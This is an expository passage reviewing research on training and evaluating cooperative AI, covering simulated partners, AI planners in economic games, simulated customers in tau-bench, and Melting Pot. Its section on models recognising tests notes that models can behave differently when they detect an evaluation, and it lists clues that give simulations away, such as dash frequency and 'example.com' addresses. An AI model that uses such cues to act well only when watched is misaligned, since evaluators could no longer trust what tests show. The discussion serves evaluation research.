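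The comparison with cells leaves out much of what keeps cells cooperative. Nearly all the cells in a body share the same genes, and most cannot reproduce outside it, so a liver cell has little to gain by not cooperating. The interests of an AI system and its users are not tied together in this way. Softmax also makes mutual dependence a condition of organic alignment. People will depend on AI systems, but a sufficiently capable system might not depend on people, and it would then be like the agent whose partner cannot retaliate. The principles could therefore hold for every interdependent group and still not apply in the cases where people most need protection.

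In *Red Button, Blue Button*, a Softmax essay, Agarwal (2026) discusses an online poll in which everybody presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red always saves the person who presses it, but pressing blue can help save others. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, but treats this as only suggestive because small changes in wording alter the answers.

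Agarwal compares social reasoning with programming. Language models learned something about code by reading it, but they improved greatly once developers trained them on tasks where a computer could check the result. Agarwal therefore proposes training models among other reasoning agents and rewarding them for finding forms of cooperation that last. But there is no equivalent check for concern for others, and a reward for lasting cooperation might teach only the reciprocity of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of Agarwal's criteria for a good norm is that it should not require everyone to be a saint. That is sensible for cooperation among equals, but such a norm may give weaker parties little protection.

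Agarwal acknowledges that cooperation in nature and society has a poor record in some respects, citing cancer, slavery and factory farming. Agents that learn among other agents might also get better at defecting and hiding their motives. Factory farming is especially relevant to whether concern generalises. People learn to cooperate among others who can reward and punish them, and most societies have protected animals much less, since animals can't do either. Some people care about animals, so concern can spread beyond those who taught it, but human history is no guarantee that it will.

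Softmax has published more argument than evidence. Agarwal reports no training results. The company now runs leagues of multiplayer games for people and their AI coding agents. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* claims that the cooperation and negotiation skills an agent learns there carry over to the real world, but gives no data to support this. Two October 2026 essays listed in Softmax's *Essays and research* discuss the sources of trust in AI and the main approaches to alignment. The leagues bring agents together with people, so they could eventually provide a test, but they rank competitors, and an agent might rise in the rankings by cooperating only when that benefits it.

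### From one simulation to another

There is more experimental evidence on transfer between simulations. McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents preferences about how rewards should be shared. They expressed each division of rewards as an angle:

*angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).*

In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation gives 3 points each, an angle of 45°. Exploiting a cooperative partner gives the exploiter 5 points and the partner 0, an angle of 0°. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. If the target is 45° and the penalty is strong enough, the agent cooperates even with a partner who cannot retaliate. It also defects against a partner who always defects, because mutual defection gives 1 point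 each, which is also 45°. This avoids the weakness of an agent that adds a share of its partner's payoff to its own.

The researchers trained some populations in which all agents had the same target and others in which targets varied. Agents from the varied populations learned policies that performed better and generalised more widely in two simulated group dilemmas. All their partners were artificial. Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, also uses only artificial partners.

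Varying the targets may therefore help agents cope with different kinds of partner, but it does not show that concern for others emerges from training, because the designers built that preference into the reward and the agents learned to satisfy it. The program also needs every player's reward to calculate the angle. People have no numerical reward, so a developer who wanted the same agent to treat people fairly would need some other measure of how well they were doing.

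*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one cooperative agent can change the behaviour of others. It uses the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language models. In each of ten rounds, each team's members take turns arguing for a choice and then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three, five and ten in rounds 5, 8 and 10, which makes defecting more tempting.

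The researchers used Kimi-K2, a large language model that cooperated well in early trials, to generate 10,000 games. They kept examples in which it cooperated whatever the other team had done and gave reasons based on everyone's welfare, and left out those in which it reasoned in terms of revenge. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on these examples to create what they call a seed agent.

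In scenarios not used in training, teams of five unmodified Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed agent raised this to 62.2%. Most of the increase came from the seed's arguments, since the team cooperated in 38% of rounds when the seed could say only how it would vote. A single seed also raised cooperation among other companies' models, from about 65% to 92% with LLaMA and from about 41% to 66% with Mistral.

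Prompting also produced this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as the seed when instructed to cooperate, but did worse without those instructions. The seed's refusal to retaliate could increase a team's losses. Against a team that always defected, a team that always cooperated would lose 150 points, while one that defected every time in response would lose 75.

Hsing and colleagues next put the fine-tuned model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Half of them use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they can help one another by trading. After agreeing on a trade, each agent may keep its promise or cheat. These are the results for two populations, both instructed to behave as exploiters:

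| | Unmodified models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trades completed | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

The fine-tuned models had never trained on this game, so some of what they learned clearly transferred. The paper's abstract describes the result as the transfer of "a seed", but the experiment compared a population in which every agent was fine-tuned with one in which none was. The result therefore does not show that one fine-tuned agent could make 99 unmodified traders more honest.

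The result is also weak evidence of concern for others. Both sides of a trade needed what the other had, and the agents remembered who had cheated them, so even a selfish agent had reason to trade honestly. Hsing and colleagues infer a change of disposition from the agents' moral self-ratings, which run from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. But the fine-tuned agents' ratings rose by only 0.046 from −0.8, which left them still close to pure self-interest.

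No people took part in either game. People might find the seed's arguments less convincing than language models do, or might agree with them and defect anyway. A more informative test would let the trained agent give up something of its own to help a person who could neither repay it nor find out if it refused.

### Dividing money among real people

Researchers have also tested a different kind of system on real groups: an AI planner that sets the terms on which people deal with one another. Because the people in these experiments still have human partners, the planner's designers have less reason to worry that people treat machines differently from how they treat each other. People may still react to the planner's decisions, however.

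Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to divide the proceeds of a shared investment. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner pays it back to the players. In most games, one player receives 10 coins per round and the other three receive fewer. The researchers compared the planner with three simple rules. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their 2 coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which the rules divide as follows:

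| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, each player gains by letting the others contribute, and contributions fell over time. Paying in proportion to coins contributed preserves the initial inequality. Paying by the fraction contributed favours the poor players, but the rich player in this example gets back only half of what they put in and may stop contributing.

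The researchers trained the planner with virtual players, neural networks that had learned from recorded games to contribute and vote as people do. The planner's reward was the number of votes it won. After testing it with real people, the researchers used the new data to update the virtual players and trained the planner again. The final version paid players mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

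New groups of real players then tried the planner and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted in a further round for money:

| Rival | Votes for the AI planner |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| People trained as referees | 63.3% |
| A planner trained with rational players | 57.2% |

The first three comparisons involved 2,508 people. The planner's advantage over the strongest simple rule was small and disappeared when the starting amounts were most unequal. The human referees had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they won, but they gave low payouts to rich players less readily than the planner did.

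The last row bears most directly on whether simulated agents must be human-like. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner the same way, but with virtual players that learned to maximise their own returns instead of imitating people. In games with unequal starting amounts, this planner neglected the rich player and paid mostly the other three, who held three of the four votes. When real people played, the rich player quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Among the 736 people who tried both planners, a clear majority preferred the one trained with human-like players.

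This comparison is well controlled because only the virtual players changed, and the outcome was measured by real people's votes. When all players started with the same amount, the two planners performed almost identically, and the one trained with human-like players won 47.9% of the votes, which was not significantly different from half. Rational players were a good enough substitute for people until inequality affected how people behaved. The study did not test a varied population of virtual players, which has often worked well in Overcooked, so we cannot conclude that imitating people was the only way to succeed.

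### Keeping a common pool alive

In the investment game, a bad round did not reduce what players received in the next one. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder problem, in which selfishness can permanently exhaust the resource. A planner allocates money from a pool of 200 units to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows and replenishes the pool. The game ends if the pool is emptied.

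The simple rules for comparison mix equal and proportional allocation. If the pool holds *R* and player *i* returned *cᵢ* in the last round, the player receives

*w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / (total returned).*

Suppose the pool holds 200 units and the players returned 50, 30, 20 and nothing. The rules would allocate:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
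| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 75 | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Under equal allocation, Player 4 is not penalised for keeping everything. Proportional allocation shuts the player out permanently, because a player who receives nothing has nothing to return and so receives nothing in the next round.

The researchers recorded several hundred games under rules with random values of *w*, and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to maximise the total that these virtual players kept over the whole game. Finally, 160 new groups of four people played 40 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. Forty groups played under each of the three simple rules and 40 under the planner.

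Only 5% of games reached the last round under equal allocation, compared with 30% under the mixed rule and 60% under proportional allocation, though never with all four players still receiving money under the proportional rule. With the planner, 65% of games reached the last round, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. The researchers report that groups with the planner kept about 150% more money than groups under proportional allocation, the most productive of the simple rules. The money was also more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 with the planner and just under 0.4 under proportional allocation.

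The planner was more generous when the pool was full. It often cut players off for keeping too much, but usually let them back in after a short time. Koster and colleagues used this pattern to write a simple rule that people could understand and that didn't need a neural network to run. It performed about as well as the planner, and players liked it better.

The virtual players predicted the human results closely for both the planner and the simple rules, even though the recordings contained no games under the planner. In Overcooked, agents often had trouble when they led a cloned cook into situations its data didn't cover. In this game, each person makes one numerical choice per round, so a model has fewer ways to go wrong. The virtual players also predicted that games under the planner would last 271 rounds on average, but no group played more than 40, so this figure is much less certain.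 The main experiment did not include a planner trained with rational or varied players, so it shows that human-like players were sufficient for this task but not whether they were necessary.

In the 2026 study *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated players on a network change their strategies by a fixed mathematical rule instead of imitating people. The trained planner yielded simple allocation rules based on the state of the resource and how many connections a player has. Testing those rules on human groups alongside rules learned from human-like players would show whether imitating people is worth the effort.

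### Changing who plays with whom

A planner can also encourage cooperation without taking or giving out money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee and colleagues (2023) trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should form or break connections. People in the experiment paid to benefit those they were connected to, so each person's earnings depended partly on their connections.

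The researchers tested the planner with 208 people in 13 groups of 16, who played for real money. By the end, these participants were cooperating 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose connections never changed. The researchers also tested earlier strategies, which separate defectors from cooperators, on another 24 groups. The planner had learned a gentler strategy of moving defectors into small neighbourhoods of very cooperative people, where the defectors tended to become more cooperative.

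This result supports using simulation to design social arrangements, but it gives little evidence about how human-like the simulated players had to be, because the main comparison was between a planner and a fixed network. Measuring the value of human-likeness would have required a second planner trained with less human-like players, as in the investment game.

None of the three studies shows that a planner acquired prosocial motives. One planner learned to win votes, another to increase what players kept, and the third to recommend connections that encouraged cooperation. A planner that only maximised its score would also use short exclusions from the common pool, because players who return can replenish it, so the exclusions don't show forgiveness, though they may look like it. If the designers had rewarded the same planner for money left over for its owner, it would have used its knowledge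 of human behaviour to get people to give up more of their own money.

These planners also avoid the problem of generalising concern, because the reward directly measures something people gain. This is easy in a game, where coins and votes can be counted, but conversations with an assistant have no built-in score.

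## Whether evaluation needs human-like agents

Developers may test AI systems with simulated partners to predict how well a system will do with real people, to rank several systems and keep the best, or to find failures before users do. Prediction requires the most human-like partners, because any difference from people that affects the outcome adds error to the predicted score. A ranking can still be correct when the scores contain large errors, and a search for failures may work better with partners who are unlike most people.

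### Wrong scores and right rankings

Suppose that 30% of real customers explain their whole problem at once, but 90% of simulated customers do. The rest of both groups give short, incomplete answers. Suppose also that Assistant A succeeds with 80% of the customers who explain everything and 60% of those who don't, while Assistant B succeeds with 70% and 30%, respectively.

| Invented figures | Success with real customers | Success with simulated customers |
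|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 66% | 78% |
| Assistant B | 42% | 66% |

Both simulated scores are too high, but A is still ahead. Now suppose the rival is Assistant C, which succeeds with 90% of the customers who explain everything and 40% of the terse ones:

| Invented figures | Success with real customers | Success with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 66% | 78% |
| Assistant C | 55% | 85% |

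This time the simulation picks the wrong assistant. The order holds only if

*(worse assistant's error) − (better assistant's error) < real gap between them*

where the error is the simulated score minus the real one. For A and B, the difference in errors is 24 − 12 = 12 points and the real gap is 24. For A and C, it is 30 − 12 = 18 points and the real gap is 11. Equal errors cancel out, however large they are. Rankings are most at risk when the systems are close, as the best ones often are.

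The simulator ranks A above C, which is correct, as long as fewer than two thirds of the simulated customers explain everything, so it does not need to match the real 30%. As in the corridor game, simulated agents need to resemble humans only where the resemblance changes the decision.

Published comparisons give mixed evidence on whether simulated agents rank AI systems as people do. In Overcooked, CECP did best with unfamiliar agents, human proxies and people. But Suh and colleagues' basic role-playing simulated user gave two assistants almost equal scores when people clearly preferred one of them.

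A stress test aims instead to find faults. If one customer in 1,000 does something that makes an assistant fail badly, a developer with representative simulated customers needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the simulated customers do it half the time, five conversations are enough. The unrepresentative customers are far more useful for finding the fault, but testing with them doesn't show how often it will occur in real use.

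The partner's behaviour still has to be possible. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to make traffic scenes harder, for example by adding a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. A pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead may reveal a fault in the car's software, but one who appears a metre in front of a fast car will not, because no driver could stop in time.

### People in place of simulated customers

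The most direct evidence on prediction comes from two 2026 studies of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people in the United States played the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the service agent throughout.

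The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, according to the benchmark's automatic check. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The researchers call this an "easy mode". In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the person playing the customer sent fragments such as a name and postcode, and took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three turns.

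The researchers combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: style of communication, how the user gives information, how the user deals with uncertainty, and signs of frustration or a change of approach. Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a count of *M* with the simulated user and *H* with people, the score is

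*100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).*

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score in the index is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. To calculate this error, the researchers sort tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The sixth score measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of a conversation match people's ratings.

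These are the results for some of the simulated users. The first row compares groups of people with one another:

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Communication style | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| HumanLM, opinion version | 46.9 | 30.1 | 19.2 |

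DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a better prediction of the agent's success rate, even though it wrote much less like a person and ranked near the bottom of the general-purpose models. Some differences in style, such as extra politeness, may have little effect on whether an agent changes the right order.

Claude's low calibration error may also be partly luck. A simulated user can make a task easier by volunteering information and harder by misunderstanding questions. These two faults can cancel out, but they might not with another agent that handles vague requests better. Close agreement with people is therefore more convincing when the simulated user also behaves like people in the ways that affect the task.

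The agent succeeded less often with each of the four simulated users that developers had fine-tuned to resemble people than with people themselves. The researchers attribute this to difficulty in following a complicated role, and one of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. How well a simulated user resembles people can depend on the kind of conversation. Suh and colleagues found that a fine-tuned user made the best training partner, but their conversations were open-ended, whereas a τ-bench customer must give the right order details and stick to precise conditions.

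Telling the model to behave more naturally did not solve the problem either. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

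### Feedback that is too positive

Language models also rated the agent differently from the people who had used it. Participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as seeming more human than participants did, by 1.11 points on a scale with a range of two. It also overestimated their willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than participants did, so its ratings were too positive about the experience but not on every measure.

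People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it passed. The check requires one exact final database, so it can reject a solution that would satisfy a customer. Later audits also found faults in some tasks. But people can misjudge the agent too, because a customer may be satisfied when the agent confirms a change that it made incorrectly. A developer who wants to predict both correct service and customer satisfaction has to measure them separately.

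### Different people and different simulators

*Lost in Simulation* first compares simulated users with one another, keeping GPT-4o as the agent for all 115 retail tasks and changing only the model that plays the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake this difference of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have been an easier customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in its training data.

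The researchers then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each was to complete four tasks from a set of 18 chosen to range in difficulty. To select the set, the researchers had run every candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

The agent's success rates with the simulated customer were too low on some tasks and too high on others, compared with its results with American participants. It succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

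Some of the first gap is probably chance, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it would sometimes complete. If every true success rate were equally likely beforehand, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average success rate of about 14%, nearly half of the 30.8%. The same calculation gives 57% for tasks with three successes, so chance explains little of the overestimate on moderate tasks. But with only three tasks at each level, one or two unusual tasks could have had a large effect.

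The simulated customer was also a better stand-in for some people than for others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

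Across all ages in the United States, the error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded significantly less often with the second group, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, dialect may not be the whole explanation. The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries.

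A change that improves the simulated customer for one group can make it worse for another. When the researchers told it to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

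Simulation also changed which faults the evaluation revealed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood or left something out. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never improve how it handles a confused customer.

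### Comparing the two customer-service studies

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and *Lost in Simulation* both find that simulated customers are too polite and tend to make the agent look better overall. In *Lost in Simulation*, the average success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with American participants. Their results differ on how much the size and direction of the error depend on the task. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and 15.1 points with Americans in *Lost in Simulation*.

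Part of this difference may come from how each team defined difficulty. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* uses the agent's average success across all the simulated users, so one model's lucky or unlucky runs hardly affect which difficulty band a task falls into. *Lost in Simulation* uses GPT-4o's own five runs. The agents and tasks also differed. The first study used GPT-5.2 on the whole benchmark, and the second used GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks.

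The first team also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their role badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening may have removed confused participants as well as careless ones. Real service agents must handle confused customers, so the 63.6% success rate with people could itself be too high.

In both studies, people pretended to have somebody else's problem. A customer with their own money at stake might explain the problem better or get angry sooner. People in each study also met only one agent, so neither shows whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly. As a compromise, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing many agents in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

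### When new traffic changes the ranking

Research on self-driving cars has compared rankings more directly, though without human drivers. The nuPlan benchmark scores planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on safety, comfort and progress. The surrounding cars often follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula described earlier for keeping a safe distance. In nuPlan they keep to the centre of their lane, so they do not cut in or swerve to avoid hazards.

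Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced this scripted traffic with SMART, a model trained on human driving, and tested 14 planners. The planners scored lower with SMART than with scripted traffic, and the size of the drop varied enough to change how some of them ranked. The researchers propose SMART as the benchmark's standard traffic.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) reports a clear reversal with another kind of learned traffic. PDM-Closed is a planner based on rules, and Diffusion-Planner is a planner that learned from data:

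| Scenes | Traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | IDM | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Random | Learned | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| Hard | IDM | 75.2 | 68.8 |
| Hard | Learned | 67.3 | 75.7 |

A developer who tested only on random scenes would choose PDM-Closed with either kind of traffic, but on hard scenes the choice depends on the traffic. Diffusion-Planner scored higher with learned traffic on both random and hard scenes, so learned traffic is not always harder.

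Neither ranking would necessarily hold in traffic with real drivers. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to generate its own possible paths, and the learned traffic in *nuPlan-R* comes from a diffusion model, the same type of model as Diffusion-Planner. Each planner may therefore have an advantage in traffic that resembles its own driving. Learned traffic looks more human, but it can still behave like one of the planners being tested.

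The scoring rules may cause some of the change. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) notes that some of them penalise a car for departing from what the recorded human driver did. Suppose the recorded driver overtook a lorry, but in the simulation another car reacts and fills the gap. A planner that sensibly stays behind the lorry loses points. The recording becomes a less useful standard as the traffic reacts more. This bias against planners that do not imitate people exists even with IDM traffic, and developers can remove it without changing the simulator.

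Developers can test driving systems in several kinds of simulated traffic and check whether the systems rank the same in each. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, uses replayed cars, IDM cars and SMART cars. A ranking that holds across all three is more credible, but all three could still miss the same human habit.

### Testing with unfamiliar agents

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar artificial partners that are not designed to imitate people. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in a game as much as they like. The test then places the agents among a held-out background population, a set of bots that took no part in their training. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test.

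The researchers trained some of the bots to have particular habits and scripted others by combining simple learned skills. One bot, for example, helps clean a shared river only if other players are cleaning. Some scenarios add a few strangers to a group of trained agents, and others put a few trained agents in a group made up mostly of strangers.

In one game, 16 players grow red, green and blue berries. Berries ripen faster when more of the field is their colour, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. A player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. One scenario places four agents that prefer red among twelve bots that plant green. The agents score highest if they accept green, so a good score is evidence that they can adapt to an unfamiliar majority.

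That ability would also be useful with people, but the score does not predict how well an agent would do with them. The designers chose the bots' habits, and people may not have the same habits or have them as often. The bots are more like a varied set of stress tests than a sample of the public. The bots may be more relevant to an AI system that will mostly interact with other AI systems.

Even within the simulation, a high score does not always mean good cooperation. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random scored higher than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of skilled bots while the others interfered, but it would be little help to a partner who needed it.

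The way Agapiou and colleagues scale the scores can mislead too. They set the worst agent's score to 0 and the best agent's to 1, using

*scaled score = (agent − worst) / (best − worst).*

Suppose a random agent earns −100, the best agent earns 10 and a third agent earns 0. If scores are scaled so that the random agent gets 0 and the best agent gets 1, the third agent gets 0.91. Similarly, in the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that it made the others look successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

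The main score doesn't measure how the bots fare, which is the most important outcome for prosocial behaviour. An agent can raise its own reward by exploiting the bots and leaving them worse off. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the bots' average reward and how evenly rewards are spread among them, as a sign of what the agent might do to people.

### Preferences that scores miss

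Even a score from games with real people can miss something important to them. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) studied people playing a cooperative card game with AI agents. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. People played with two agents without knowing which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning and was among the best agents of its kind.

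Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer the learned agent to SmartBot and to do better with it. They found no significant difference in game scores, and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about the experience. A simulated player that predicted the scores perfectly would not have revealed this preference.

Tests without human-like partners can also help predict which AI teammates people will prefer. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) measured the behaviour of many Hanabi agents in several ways as they played with one another, then asked 241 people to play with some of the agents. According to the abstract, some measures from the games between agents predicted people's preferences better than the score a person and an agent achieved together. These included the variety of an agent's actions and its ability to work with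 other AI agents. The researchers still needed real people to discover which measures were useful.

Developers also need a reliable way to ask people about the experience of cooperating. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) proposes two questionnaires on cooperation and the feeling of being a team. It develops them with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a scripted agent and a learned agent.

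### When a model recognises a test

An unrealistic test has a further problem if the system under test can tell that it is a test. The argument runs as follows:

1. A simulated situation has features that are rare in real use.
2. A capable language model can notice them and conclude that it is in a test.
3. The model then behaves differently from how it would in real use.
4. The test therefore gives a misleading picture of real behaviour.

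The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites several studies, including Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), as evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. The Foundation thinks the risk of this is greatest in scenarios that are very different from current uses of language models, which is true of many games about cooperation.

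The 2026 τ-bench studies found many clues that could reveal a simulation to an agent, though they did not test whether agents recognised it. In the small test with GPT-5-mini, 59% of the simulated customer's messages contained a dash, about 35 times the 1.7% rate in people's messages. An agent that had learned this difference could identify the simulated customer almost immediately.

An AI system that recognises a customer as artificial may still not recognise that it is being tested, because real customers can also send AI systems to deal with a company. Making the simulated customer more human-like would not remove every clue that the interaction is a test. In *Lost in Simulation*, both people and simulated users gave email addresses ending in "example.com", which no real customer would have. To hide a test, a developer may need to make the accounts, tools and consequences realistic as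 well as the customer.

How much this matters depends on the system and the purpose. An Overcooked agent that learned only to cook has no concept of a test. A language model may recognise a test of ability, but the results may still be informative if it tries its best, though it could hide an ability. The danger is greater when a developer wants to know whether a model will deceive or exploit people, because a model that behaves well during a test it recognises may not continue to do so afterwards. Cannell's sealed worlds are meant to solve this problem.

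### Measuring the parts of cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the abilities and tendencies that lead to cooperation instead of simulating whole social situations. Besides the problem of recognition, it objects that tests such as the prisoner's dilemma are much simpler than real situations and that language models have probably read about them in training. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's choice even when the payoffs stay the same. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate by accident, which would give false reassurance about a more capable successor.

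The proposal distinguishes capabilities, which are what an agent can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. An agent might be able to deceive people but seldom do so. Its list of properties falls into five groups:

- Basic motives, such as altruism, spite and patience.
- Understanding of itself and others, including the ability to judge whom to trust.
- Communication and commitments, such as keeping a promise when it is costly.
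- Recognising and following social norms.
- Strategic ability, including how easily others can exploit the agent.

Researchers would need to learn how each property affects interactions between agents, and then measure how strongly a given agent shows it. For example, the Foundation cites a 2024 study in which agents used shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way. A developer could test for this habit with many short, varied tasks, without simulating a whole community. Such tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

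Many evaluations would not need a human-like partner. To test whether an agent keeps promises that go against its interests, a developer can give it a promise to keep and a reason to break it. But the same agent might treat a powerful company and a lonely customer differently, and a single average would hide the difference. The Foundation acknowledges that agents may show a property in one group and not in another.

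Behaviour is also difficult to predict from separate measurements. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, an altruistic agent with an *α* of 2/3 may benefit a partner who cooperates but be exploited by one who always defects. The effect of altruism therefore depends on the agent's other properties and on whom it meets. The Foundation recognises that the properties overlap, and that leaving one out or defining it badly could undermine earlier results. It also doubts that the propensities of current models reveal much about future ones, because developers now fine-tune most models to be helpful and harmless and may train later agents for other purposes.

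For these reasons, the Foundation would keep simulations as a check on its predictions. If researchers predict that agents with certain properties will share a resource fairly, they can put such agents together in a simulation and see whether they do. When the prediction concerns people, the simulated group still has to respond to the agent as people would. Otherwise, the researchers need a group of real people.
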